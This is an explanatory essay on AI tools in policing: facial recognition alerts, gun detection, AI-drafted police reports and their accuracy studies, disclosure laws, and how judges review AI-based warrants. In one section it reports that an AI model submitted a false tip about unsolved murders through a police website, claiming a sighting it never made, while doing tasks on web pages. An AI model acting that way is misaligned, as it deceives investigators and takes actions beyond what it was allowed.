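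Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts concerned black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the fair comparison is with the people who walked past the cameras, not London's population as a whole. Still, the Met should find out whether the pattern continues.

A correct alert often gives officers no reason to arrest anyone. In four London deployments in early January 2026, the Met recorded 33 alerts, none of them false. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action on 14 alerts. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* points out that most of the people flagged in the annual figures weren't wanted for arrest.

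### Before and after the stop

Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that all nine wrong alerts led to a conversation with the person flagged, and none led to an arrest. So officers apparently caught all nine mistakes by talking to people rather than by looking at the pictures, unless the force left out alerts that operators had rejected on screen. In London, officers didn't stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Operators may have rejected those four matches, or officers may have lost sight of the people.

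For a 2019 report, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six deployments during the Met's early trials and analysed 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, but most of them, 14, were the wrong person. Fussey and Murray thought that officers tended to presume they should intervene when the system produced a match.

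Those proportions don't apply to the systems of 2026, which are far more accurate. But an officer whose last thirty alerts were right may be less careful with the next one. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* points to a growing body of research suggesting that live facial recognition changes what officers find suspicious and so weakens the human check.

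Even a stop without an arrest can be frightening. In February 2024, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, with a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, then threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. The Met says nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert. That is compatible with this account, because a count of arrests leaves out stops like Thompson's.

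### A casino match in Reno

More time to check an alert doesn't help if the officer explains away what he finds. In September 2023, facial recognition software at the Peppermill casino in Reno flagged Jason Killinger as he was leaving. It had falsely matched him, supposedly with 100% certainty, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Security guards stopped Killinger, and Reno police came and arrested him, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

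Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The rookie officer, Richard Jager, noticed the conflict and phoned his sergeant, Carl DeSantis. DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that a fingerprint search could confirm who he was. Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs.

Jager had good evidence against the match, time to think and a supervisor to ask, but he still trusted the match. The sergeant in effect advised him to arrest Killinger first and find out afterward whether there were grounds for it. Jager suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to get a false identity, which he then used to visit a casino that had banned him only for taking a nap. The detective who later reviewed the case found no evidence of a conspiracy.

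In a deposition in January 2026, Jager took full responsibility. He testified that an arrest based on a face match requires corroboration and that he had none. He also said that Reno officers customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and that he had made such arrests many times, possibly hundreds. The department had no policy on the technology. Court filings by the city's lawyers suggest that officers considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked for its help identifying suspects. Jager has since attended a training session and says he wouldn't make the same decision again.

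The former casino guard who estimated that up to half the alerts were false said under oath that colleagues regularly joked about them, Biometric Update reported. He described minimal training, constant pressure to make arrests, and up to a dozen false matches a day that the system scored at 100%. His account is one person's recollection, but even at the security director's figure of 10%, an officer who made 100 arrests on unfiltered alerts would have arrested about 10 wrong people.

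The casino has settled with Killinger. In March 2026, Judge Miranda Du let him add a claim against the city over its training. His lawyers have since asked her to rule without a trial that the city is liable. Their policing expert argues that the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man.

### Alerts about guns

If an alert concerns a gun, officers have a strong reason to act first and check later. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's AI system, which monitored cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, classified a crumpled Doritos bag as a possible gun. The bag belonged to 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was outside with friends after football practice. Armed police made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, and found no weapon.

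The principal told families in a letter that the school district's security department had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. Apparently unaware of the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, because the system is supposed to send an image quickly to people who can check it. The software did work that way, but a cancellation can only protect people if it reaches everyone who received the alert.

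Gunshot detectors direct police to a location but don't identify a suspect. Microphones record a bang, software estimates where it came from, and the company's reviewers decide whether it sounds like gunfire. In a 2021 report, Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from one such system, ShotSpotter, covering January 2020 to May 2021. Officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. The other alerts weren't necessarily false, because people who fire guns tend to leave and shell casings are easy to miss in the dark, but officers usually found nothing to confirm an alert.

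The inspector general also found stop reports in which officers cited the frequency of past alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down. That reason applies to everyone in the area, just as a crime forecast for a street corner applies to everyone standing there. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024.

American courts have counted a gunshot alert towards reasonable suspicion alongside other facts. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that a police officer in Peoria, Illinois, had lawfully stopped a car leaving the area of an alert. It was the middle of the night, the officer knew of emergency calls about the shots, and he saw no other cars. The majority doubted that a single alert would have been enough by itself. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because she thought the officer had too little evidence connecting that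 particular car to the shooting.

### Face scans on a phone

US immigration officers can start a face search themselves with Mobile Fortify, an app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs and returns a possible identity with immigration details. The news site 404 Media revealed the app's existence in 2025.

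In October 2025, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated the app's matches as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner. If his account is right, ICE's policy allowed officers to repeat the mistake made in Reno. In January 2026, 404 Media reported on an Oregon case in which the app had returned two different names for the same woman, so at least one was wrong.

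The Met began a six-month trial of handheld face searches in November 2026. Its devices use the same algorithm as Mobile Fortify, NEC's NeoFace, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*. The Met's system returns the best match above a threshold, and a trained officer has to assess it. Under the force's rules, a possible match doesn't establish identity on its own. If both agencies do what they have said, officers could accept a Londoner's passport as evidence against a false match but might disregard an American's birth certificate.

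### A murder tip from an AI model

Police may also receive tips that an AI system has made up. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

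The police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it in October. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the tip had gone to spam and never reached the unit that vets tips. Officials didn't explain why. The false tip did no apparent harm to the investigation, but there is no evidence that a detective read it and recognized it as false. A detective who had received it would have had a vague sighting and no witness to question.

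### How to test whether officers reject bad alerts

A low number of wrongful arrests doesn't show that officers check alerts carefully. If officers in Western Australia had approved every alert without checking it, they would still have been right 283 times out of 292. To find out whether checking helps, a force has to record how many wrong alerts its staff reject on screen, how many they discover during a stop, and how many they discover only after an arrest.

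British forces already publish part of this. The Met's records and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) separate confirmed from unconfirmed alerts. On 12 December 2025, the Manchester force recorded 15 alerts in the city centre, classing 13 as confirmed true alerts and two as unconfirmed true alerts. It reported a false alert rate of zero, but that rate was too low if either unconfirmed alert was for the wrong person.

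False alerts are now so rare that a force would have to wait years to learn much from them, so it could create some. It could put photographs of volunteers' lookalikes on a test watchlist, ask the volunteers to walk past the cameras, and count how many false matches the operators reject. It should also include volunteers whose own photographs are on the list, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The operators shouldn't know which alerts are tests.

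Eurasia Review recommends that police report wrong alerts as a share of both scans and alerts, along with the interventions that followed and any serious errors found later. Those figures would be more informative if police also reported the length of each stop, the use of handcuffs and the ethnicity of the person stopped. For gun alerts, schools and police should record how long a cancellation takes to reach the officers on their way. ICE could publish how often its officers let someone go because the person's documents contradicted the app.

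## Is an AI-drafted report still the officer's sworn account?

After a stop or an arrest, an officer has to write down why it happened. If software writes the first draft and she corrects and signs it, the report is still legally hers. People have long sworn to statements that others wrote, such as affidavits drafted by their lawyers. But a sworn report is only as reliable as the officer's own knowledge, so a judge has good reason to ask whether she would have described events the same way without a draft in front of her.

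### From body-camera audio to a sworn statement

The best-known drafting tool is Axon's Draft One. After an officer uploads her body-camera footage, software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a police report narrative with blanks for details she has to supply. She edits the text, signs a statement that it is accurate, and copies it into the department's records. Truleo sells a similar product, though KQED reported that it was less widely adopted.

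Draft One works from audio. According to the EFF, a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, whose department tried the tool, pointed out that if officers "saw something but didn't say it", the camera won't pick it up. The software has no record of a smell of alcohol or a hand moving towards a pocket unless somebody mentioned it. Nor does it have a record of what the officer was thinking, although the legality of a stop depends on what she knew when she made it.

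Recorded speech can mislead too. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the transcript suggests that he resisted and doesn't record that he was still. The EFF asks what the software does with a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show he is listening, since a draft might present this as agreement or even a confession. The ACLU (2024) also cites studies in which speech recognition transcribed African American Vernacular English much less accurately than other speech.

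In the drill theft, suppose a patrol officer asks the store manager whether the thief had a grey jacket and a beard. The manager says "yeah, yeah" and then "I mean, I only saw him from the side." The AI draft might read: "The manager confirmed that the suspect had a grey jacket and a beard." That sentence leaves out the manager's doubt, although nothing in it is invented. The officer may not notice the omission, because the sentence is close to what she remembers. The detective then copies it into her affidavit for a search of Daniel Marsh's flat, and the magistrate reads a firm description from an eyewitness.

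The narrative can also reach a judge directly, in the statement of probable cause that police file after an arrest without a warrant. In a 2026 drink-driving case in Arizona, a state trooper used Truleo to help write that statement.

### Evidence searches and warrant applications

Police use evidence-search tools earlier in an investigation. Longeye, a startup whose customers include the police in Redmond, Washington, sells software that transcribes and searches the recordings and documents in a case file. A detective can ask it about a grey jacket or a stolen drill and get the relevant passages without listening to days of jail calls.

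The detective can check a passage the tool finds by playing the recording, but checking what the tool missed is much harder. Suppose a case file contains ten relevant remarks, eight that point to Marsh and two that point to someone else. If she searches only for Marsh's name, she might get all eight and neither of the others. Her affidavit could then quote those eight accurately and still mislead the magistrate. To guard against this, she would also have to search for other suspects and keep a record of her searches.

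There is very little reliable evidence about products that write search-warrant affidavits. There seems to be no independent test of one, no count of the departments using one, and no reported ruling on an affidavit that police are known to have produced with one. Officers can also use an ordinary chatbot without their department buying anything. Police1 reported that US District Judge Sara Ellis, in litigation over immigration enforcement in Chicago, learned that at least one federal agent had used ChatGPT to help prepare a use-of-force report. She questioned the agents' credibility, partly because official accounts differed from the video. An appeals court later vacated her preliminary injunction because the dispute was moot, so the case set no rule about AI-drafted reports.

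### Blanks, planted errors and signatures

Axon responds to these problems by requiring an officer to review the draft, with several features meant to make sure she does. The blanks force her to add something from memory. A department can require officers to change a minimum share of the text, or have the software insert a deliberate mistake for them to find. Finally, the officer signs an acknowledgment that the report is accurate.

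Phoenix police are using planted errors in a 90-day trial of Draft One that runs until the end of 2026. Ann O'Brien, the city councillor who pushed for the trial, said every draft contains an error that the officer must find before signing, so officers can't "just check a box", according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026).

Planting errors in drafts is worth doing because it should catch officers who don't read them at all, but it doesn't show that officers who do read them would catch a realistic mistake. Suppose officers review 100 drafts with one planted error in each, and find 95 of the planted errors and 38 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were 40 in total and only two got through. If officers spot only half of the real errors, there were 76, and 38 ended up in signed reports. The department would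 see the same figures in both cases. To estimate how many real errors officers miss, it would have to plant errors that resemble real ones, such as a missing "I think" or a remark attributed to the wrong person.

If officers must edit a minimum share of the draft, an officer can comply by changing "vehicle" to "car", and she has to make pointless changes if the draft was already right. Blanks are more useful because the officer has to fill them with facts. But the software can only leave a blank where something seems to be missing, so it may not leave one for a knife that nobody mentioned.

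The most demanding check is to compare the draft with the video. Arizona's Department of Public Safety, whose trooper made the drink-driving arrest, requires officers to do this and to verify times, names, locations and actions, a department representative told ABC News for *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). A supervisor must then review the report. Watching all of a 40-minute roadside stop takes 40 minutes, which is longer than many reports take to write, so a department may not be able to require the full check and still save much time.

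### Time saved and quality lost

Departments that use the tools have reported saving time. In Campbell, California, officers said Draft One saved them about 50 hours in the first month of testing. KQED reported that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with the tool and 23 without it. In a demonstration, a sheriff's deputy in Pima County, Arizona, used Draft One to complete a report in five minutes that would otherwise have taken him 30, according to Fox News' *Arizona sheriff's office utilizing new AI program*.

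The Pima County figure comes from a demonstration and the Campbell figure from officers' own estimates. Fort Collins did compare two groups of reports, but unless the department assigned the tool at random, officers may have used it mainly for simple incidents such as shoplifting, which take less time to write up with or without it. Anchorage found no time savings in its trial.

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, ran a better test with colleagues, reported in *No Man's Hand* (2024). In a randomised controlled trial, they assigned 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized department to write reports with or without Draft One. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should differ only by luck. The researchers also registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Across 755 reports,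 the tool made no significant difference to the time officers spent writing. A second analysis, covering 6,084 reports over a full year, gave the same result.

The trial is stronger evidence than the departments' own figures, though one trial in one department can't rule out savings elsewhere or with a later version of the software. Adams also cites a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Officers may also be poor judges of how much time they save. In a survey after a randomised trial at one department, 48% of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time, yet they rated its effect on speed about the same as officers who hadn't used it.

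The later study of report quality also supports the sceptics, though less clearly. Adams and his colleagues recruited 92 police supervisors, with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, to rate a set of 80 reports for clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness. Twenty of the reports had been drafted with Draft One. The supervisors didn't know which, and their guesses were no better than chance. The AI-assisted reports had longer words and were harder to read. They scored no better overall and significantly worse on accuracy. According to the ACLU, which quotes Adams at length, the estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile for accuracy to the 36th.

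The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.038, so if the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. But supervisors rated five qualities. If the tool affected none of them and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 18%. That figure is rough because ratings of the same report are probably related, but another study should replicate the result before anyone relies on it heavily. The result also reflects how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not how many false statements they contained.

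Adams and colleagues found that supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them anyway. The lower ratings are what one would expect for a tool that works only from a transcript. Arizona's state police and the police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, rely on a supervisor's approval as their last check before a report becomes official. If the supervisors in the study are typical, an incomplete report will often pass this check.

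Axon's own study had a more favourable result. It asked 24 experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion to review ten narratives each, so that two people rated every narrative. Axon says the experts weren't told which narratives came from Draft One. According to Axon's *Draft One* quality overview, the AI-assisted narratives scored better for terminology and coherence and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The overview doesn't include accuracy among these qualities, so the two studies mostly measured different things, and Axon's results are compatible with a tool that writes smoothly but gets some facts wrong.

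### Generated suspicion

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) makes the broadest argument about these tools. Ferguson begins by noting that a police report may be the only official record of an incident, and that it shapes decisions on probable cause, pretrial detention, plea bargains and whether a court excludes evidence. For more than a century, someone who had been at the scene wrote the report, but now a language model can write most of it while the officer fills in a few facts.

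The suspicion in such a report is "generative" because software helped produce the words that justify the stop or arrest. A language model predicts what text is likely to come next, and in a police report the likely text is an account of a justified arrest. If an officer stopped Marsh on a vague feeling, the model could arrange the recorded facts into a fluent draft that makes the stop look reasoned. The officer might then come to believe she had those reasons at the time. The ACLU argues that once an officer has read a detailed draft, she may be unable to separate what she remembers from what she read, and she can't undo this by editing carefully.

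In a statement to GeekWire responding to criticism of this kind, Axon said it has built in safeguards "to minimize speculation or embellishments", tests its products rigorously, and expects a human officer to edit, review and approve every narrative. Defenders can add that reports written without AI are not pure records of what officers saw either. New York officers, for example, ticked "furtive movements" on stop forms for years. A draft based on a recording might also preserve a witness's exact words better than one an officer writes from memory after a ten-hour shift.

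That last point is strong where speech is what matters, as in a witness interview, but weaker for the reasons behind a stop, which may never have been spoken aloud. The dispute is partly about facts that nobody has collected, because vendors haven't published independent tests of how often their drafts are wrong. Green argues that without such tests, prosecutors and defence lawyers can't judge how reliable the tools are. Police departments are badly placed to run the tests themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that about three-quarters of American agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few technical staff.

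### What the defence loses with the first draft

The EFF reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One didn't keep the first draft or any later version. The officer pasted the text into her report, and the draft was deleted when she closed the window. An Axon employee said the company didn't store drafts "by design", because it didn't want to create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

Suppose the report on Marsh's arrest says he "appeared nervous and looked towards the exit". If the officer added that sentence to the draft, it is her own observation. If the software wrote it, it may have no basis, because a microphone can't record where someone looks. A defence lawyer could find out which it was by checking the software's draft. Without that draft, he has to ask the officer, who may not remember. Running the software again wouldn't settle the question, since it might produce different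 text from the same audio.

The draft can also show what the officer took out. If it contained the manager's remark about seeing the thief only from the side and the final report doesn't, the lawyer can fairly ask why the officer deleted it, though the reason may be innocent.

A saved draft can show whether the officer or the language model first claimed that Marsh looked towards the exit. The video can't show that, and it shows whether he looked only if the camera was pointing at him. Supporters of deletion reasonably argue that officers have always crossed out sentences and thrown away notes, and that the surviving video is better evidence than any draft. But when officers cross out their own sentences, the same person wrote both versions, which isn't true when they replace a language model's. Storing a few pages of text costs almost nothing, so the main drawback for those who want drafts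 deleted is that somebody might use them.

### Two orders in Maricopa County

Two decisions by Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Superior Court in Maricopa County, Arizona, have drawn attention to these questions. The first concerned Anthony Quidera, whom a state trooper arrested on 29 October 2026 for driving under the influence. The trooper wrote that Quidera had driven over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone, smelled of alcohol, had bloodshot eyes and showed six out of six signs of impairment in an eye-movement test. The trooper also reported open containers in the car. The narrative ended with a disclosure that it had been "generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and that all the facts were "based solely on the officer's account".

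Fenzel released Quidera. He wrote that he didn't know how much of the narrative an AI system had written, and that the officer's original account wasn't in the file. He therefore couldn't weigh the allegations, and wrote that "the Court is unable to determine probable cause at this time", ABC15 reported. He didn't find that the trooper's facts were false or too weak, and he didn't bar police from using AI. He also said the case could go ahead, and Quidera was later charged.

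One objection is that the trooper had taken responsibility for the statement, and its facts would ordinarily be more than enough for a drink-driving arrest. A judge doesn't normally ask who typed a report. But it mattered whether the trooper had dictated the facts or the software had drawn them from a recording, and the disclosure didn't make that clear. Its phrase "based on" can cover anything from correcting the spelling to composing the whole narrative. A short supplementary statement from the trooper might have solved the problem.

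The second order concerned Vivian Rodriguez, whom Gilbert police arrested on 12 November after a domestic disturbance. Relatives alleged that she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. The officer acknowledged using Draft One and wrote that they had reviewed and edited the report and believed it matched their recollection.

Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge of aggravated assault, for reasons unrelated to AI. There wasn't enough information to show that the alleged victim reasonably feared imminent injury, and the narrative described no specific threats or movement towards the victim. He did find probable cause for the two misdemeanours, disorderly conduct and criminal damage, but added that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he had little information about how much AI had contributed to the narrative. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County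 Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) says he declined to find probable cause in both cases, which is only partly true of the second.

The orders are a little hard to reconcile. Neither officer explained how much the software had written, yet Fenzel decided the misdemeanour charges in one case and couldn't decide anything in the other. The Gilbert officer said they had edited the report and compared it with their memory, which may explain the difference. Neither order binds other judges. Arizona's Supreme Court has asked a committee to recommend standards for judges' own use of AI, a separate question from what police should disclose, with a status report due by March 2027.

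On 10 November, two days before Rodriguez's arrest, Tom Van Dorn of the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies a suggested disclosure of AI use. Grigg (2026) reported on the email in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, after ABC15 obtained it. Van Dorn admitted that prosecutors didn't yet know what judges wanted. In his draft, the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, that every fact came from the officer's own investigation, and that AI played no part in determining probable cause.

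That wording suits an officer who wrote her own account and had software tidy it, but not one who used Draft One, which composes the first version from a recording. An officer who used Draft One and signed this statement could be making a false claim about how she wrote the report, and a defence lawyer could question her about it. Every officer who uses the template also makes the same claim, so a judge like Fenzel can't tell from it how much AI contributed in a particular case. Attaching the first draft would let the judge see this.

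### Disclosure laws and refusals

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires any police report written wholly or partly with AI to carry a disclosure that names the program. The officer must sign to verify that she has reviewed the report and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on. Under the law, a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't treat the software's mistakes as things the officer said, but he can still compare the draft with the final report.

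Utah's Senate Bill 180 of 2025 requires less. AI-assisted reports must include a disclaimer and a certification that the author has checked them for accuracy, but the department doesn't have to keep the draft. A judge in Fenzel's position would learn from the disclaimer that AI was involved, which he already knew, but not how much of the report it wrote.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, went further than either state. In September 2024 they became the first in the country to announce publicly that they wouldn't accept narratives produced with the help of AI, whether from Draft One or a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Their memo to police, which GeekWire published, gave the example of an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. The prosecutors worried that officers would miss small errors like this and certify the report under penalty of perjury.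 They left open the possibility of accepting AI-assisted narratives once the technology improves.

A refusal is simple and avoids arguments about how much AI is too much. But both refusals and disclosure laws depend on officers admitting they used AI, since experienced supervisors in Adams's study couldn't identify the AI-assisted reports by reading them. The Fenzel orders give officers a reason not to admit it, because a trooper who disclosed his AI use saw his suspect released, while one who kept quiet might have had no trouble. California's required record of who used the tool gives auditors a way to catch undisclosed use of the department's own software, but it won't show when an officer pastes notes into a chatbot on her phone.

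Atstupenas, the lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, tells departments to be ready to say who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether they can prove how it was produced. He also warns that officers may read less closely after dozens of drafts that seem accurate, and a signature doesn't show how closely they read.

### Comparing drafts, reports and video

Researchers could settle much of this by comparing the first draft, the signed report and the video for the same incidents. They would need a few departments willing to choose at random, for each incident, whether the officer writes the report alone or starts from an AI draft. Reviewers who don't know which method the officer used would list every factual claim in the signed report and mark it as supported by the video, contradicted by it, or impossible to check. They would also note important facts in the video that the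 report leaves out, especially those that favour the suspect.

For the AI-assisted reports, the researchers would then trace each mistake to the software or the officer, and count how many of the software's mistakes the officer corrected before signing. That count would show directly whether human review works.

A study needs to compare AI-assisted reports with reports officers write alone, because officers make mistakes too. If 4% of ordinary reports and 8% of AI-assisted reports contain a serious false statement, the study would need about 550 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drafts caused no more errors than memory does, and officers caught most of them, King County's refusal would be hard to defend. A signature and a disclaimer would be poor protection if officers signed reports without correcting most of the software's mistakes.

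Video can't show whether an officer felt threatened or noticed a bulge in a pocket. To check such claims, half of the officers using AI could record a brief account in their own words before seeing the draft. If the signed reports contained reasons for the stop that were missing from the earlier accounts, and this happened more often than in reports written without AI, that would be good evidence for Ferguson's concern.

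Phoenix has the footage and the signed reports, and could keep the drafts. The measures announced for its trial include overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend writing, but not the accuracy of the reports.

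## How judges review AI-based warrants, and who is liable for a wrong one

An American judge can stop a bad AI lead before a search or arrest by refusing the warrant. If the warrant has already been issued, a court can still exclude the evidence or let a wrongly arrested person sue. Either way, the judge depends heavily on what the officer chose to write in the affidavit.

### Three minutes per application

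The best evidence on how judges review warrants before they are issued comes from Utah, where police apply through an electronic system that timestamps each step. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 applications from three years of the system's records. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. They approved over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually.

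Police have little reason to submit an application they expect a judge to reject, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that judges are careless. The review times are more worrying. After accounting for the length and complexity of the affidavits, the researchers concluded that judges probably hadn't read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full. They also closely studied a random sample of approved warrants and found some in which the review had clearly failed.

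The study covers only Utah, though de Figueiredo and colleagues argue that the state is fairly representative. They also acknowledge that judges work under political, economic and logistical constraints. Timestamps don't measure how hard a judge was thinking, and an experienced judge may need very little time for a routine application. The electronic system doesn't seem to cause the speed, because a 1985 study of 84 observed warrant proceedings found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

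These figures cover all warrants, not just those based on AI, but they give a rough idea of how much attention a judge might give an AI lead. In a Cleveland murder case discussed below, the main factual passage of the detective's affidavit runs to about 500 words. A judge reading at an ordinary speed would need about two minutes to read it, so a three-minute review would leave about one minute to consider where the suspect's name came from.

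### Questions for the detective

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that advises American state courts, offers judges a bench card (a short reference sheet) called *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*. The NCSC warns that tools such as facial recognition make warrant applications harder to assess and call for "heightened scrutiny". The card covers the reliability, sufficiency and source of the information, especially in emergencies. The NCSC also recommends it to police and prosecutors, so they know what judges will expect.

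In the drill theft, a magistrate concerned about the source of the information could ask the detective which person ran the face search, what software they used, and which picture they searched. To judge reliability, the magistrate would want to know how blurred the still was and how many other candidates the search returned. To judge sufficiency, the magistrate could ask what connects Daniel Marsh to the theft apart from the match.

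The magistrate could cover all of this by phone in a few minutes. The magistrate has to ask, because Marsh has no lawyer there to do it. But a magistrate who doesn't know that police used AI has no particular reason to ask about it. Commissioner Fenzel questioned the Arizona trooper's AI-assisted narrative only because the trooper had disclosed how he wrote it.

### When the affidavit leaves out the AI

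If the detective writes that "investigative tools identified Daniel Marsh as the man in the video", the magistrate might imagine a fingerprint, a licence plate or a witness. He can't allow for the weaknesses of a face search he hasn't heard about, so he may give the claim far more weight than it deserves.

The main remedy comes from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let defendants challenge the truth of a warrant affidavit. Courts start by presuming that the affidavit is valid. Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio appeals court opinion in the Cleveland case, explains how the challenge works:

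1. The defendant must make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. The court must then hold a hearing.
2. At the hearing, the defendant must prove the deliberate or reckless falsehood by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not.
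3. The court sets the false material aside and asks whether the rest of the affidavit establishes probable cause. If it doesn't, the warrant is void and the court excludes what police found.

An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant it to mislead the judge or was reckless about whether it would. The court then considers whether the affidavit would still show probable cause with the missing facts added.

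So a court can uphold a warrant even if the officer lied. If the detective's affidavit also described an online advertisement in Marsh's name for the stolen drills, a court could disregard everything about the face search and still uphold the warrant. The warrant would be invalid if the only remaining evidence were a grey jacket.

The test also means that the more a detective trusts AI software, the harder it is to prove that she was reckless. Ohio courts define reckless disregard as having serious doubts about whether a statement is true, and a detective who thinks a 93% similarity score means a 93% chance of guilt may have no doubts at all. But if her department's policy or the match report included a warning that a match is only a lead, she can't easily claim that she thought it was an identification.

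The ACLU uses the same reasoning in Robert Dillon's lawsuit over his arrest in Florida. It argues that no reasonable magistrate would have found probable cause if the affidavit had mentioned, among other things, the poor quality of the image used in the search.

Defendants also have to learn that police used AI before they can challenge its omission. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with two other groups in the Cleveland case, cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states. The newspaper found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that police had used facial recognition.

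In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered prosecutors to disclose how police had used facial recognition to identify Tybear Miles, who is charged with a 2021 murder. One search ranked Miles eighth among ten possible matches, and another returned five different pictures of him as its top five. A lawyer who saw only the second list would think the match was much stronger than one who saw both would. According to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026), prosecutors must hand over the original photograph, the name and maker of the software, and public information about its error rates. They don't have to produce the source code unless the defence asks for it and shows good reason, but the original photograph is probably more useful to most defence lawyers than the code.

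### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

The most forceful American ruling on an undisclosed facial recognition search arose from a failed attempt to cash a cheque. Diario Judicial, an Argentine legal news site, published a detailed account of the decision. On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez presented a suspicious cheque and a Texas driving licence at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought the licence was fake and refused to cash the cheque, and the man left. Security cameras had a clear view of his face.

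Ryan Kilmer, a Florence police detective, confirmed that the licence was fake and ran a still from the video through a facial recognition system, which linked the still to a mugshot and to a Facebook profile under another name. For reasons that remain unclear, Kilmer concluded that the profile belonged to the man in the mugshot, Alain Vizcay Osorio. Judging by the pictures in the court file, Osorio and the man at the bank were both black and had facial hair, but differed in head shape, haircut, features and complexion.

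In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools", compared it with the video, and concluded that the two men matched. He didn't mention facial recognition. A court issued an arrest warrant, and police in Florida arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025. (ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024, but the 2025 date fits the rest of the case better.) Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, was held until he got bail on 24 January.

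In March, a grand jury indicted Osorio on two forgery-related charges. Grand jurors normally hear only the prosecution's evidence, so they may well have relied on the same detective's conclusion. Prosecutors dropped the case for good in May, after Osorio used his work records to prove that he had been in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. Neither the court that issued the warrant nor the grand jury had caught the error.

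Osorio sued Kilmer under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people seek damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights. Kilmer asked the court to reject the claims on the written pleadings alone. Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky refused on 6 November 2026. He held that the Fourth Amendment bars detectives from delegating the assessment of probable cause to AI. Police can't arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to the words quoted by ID Tech.

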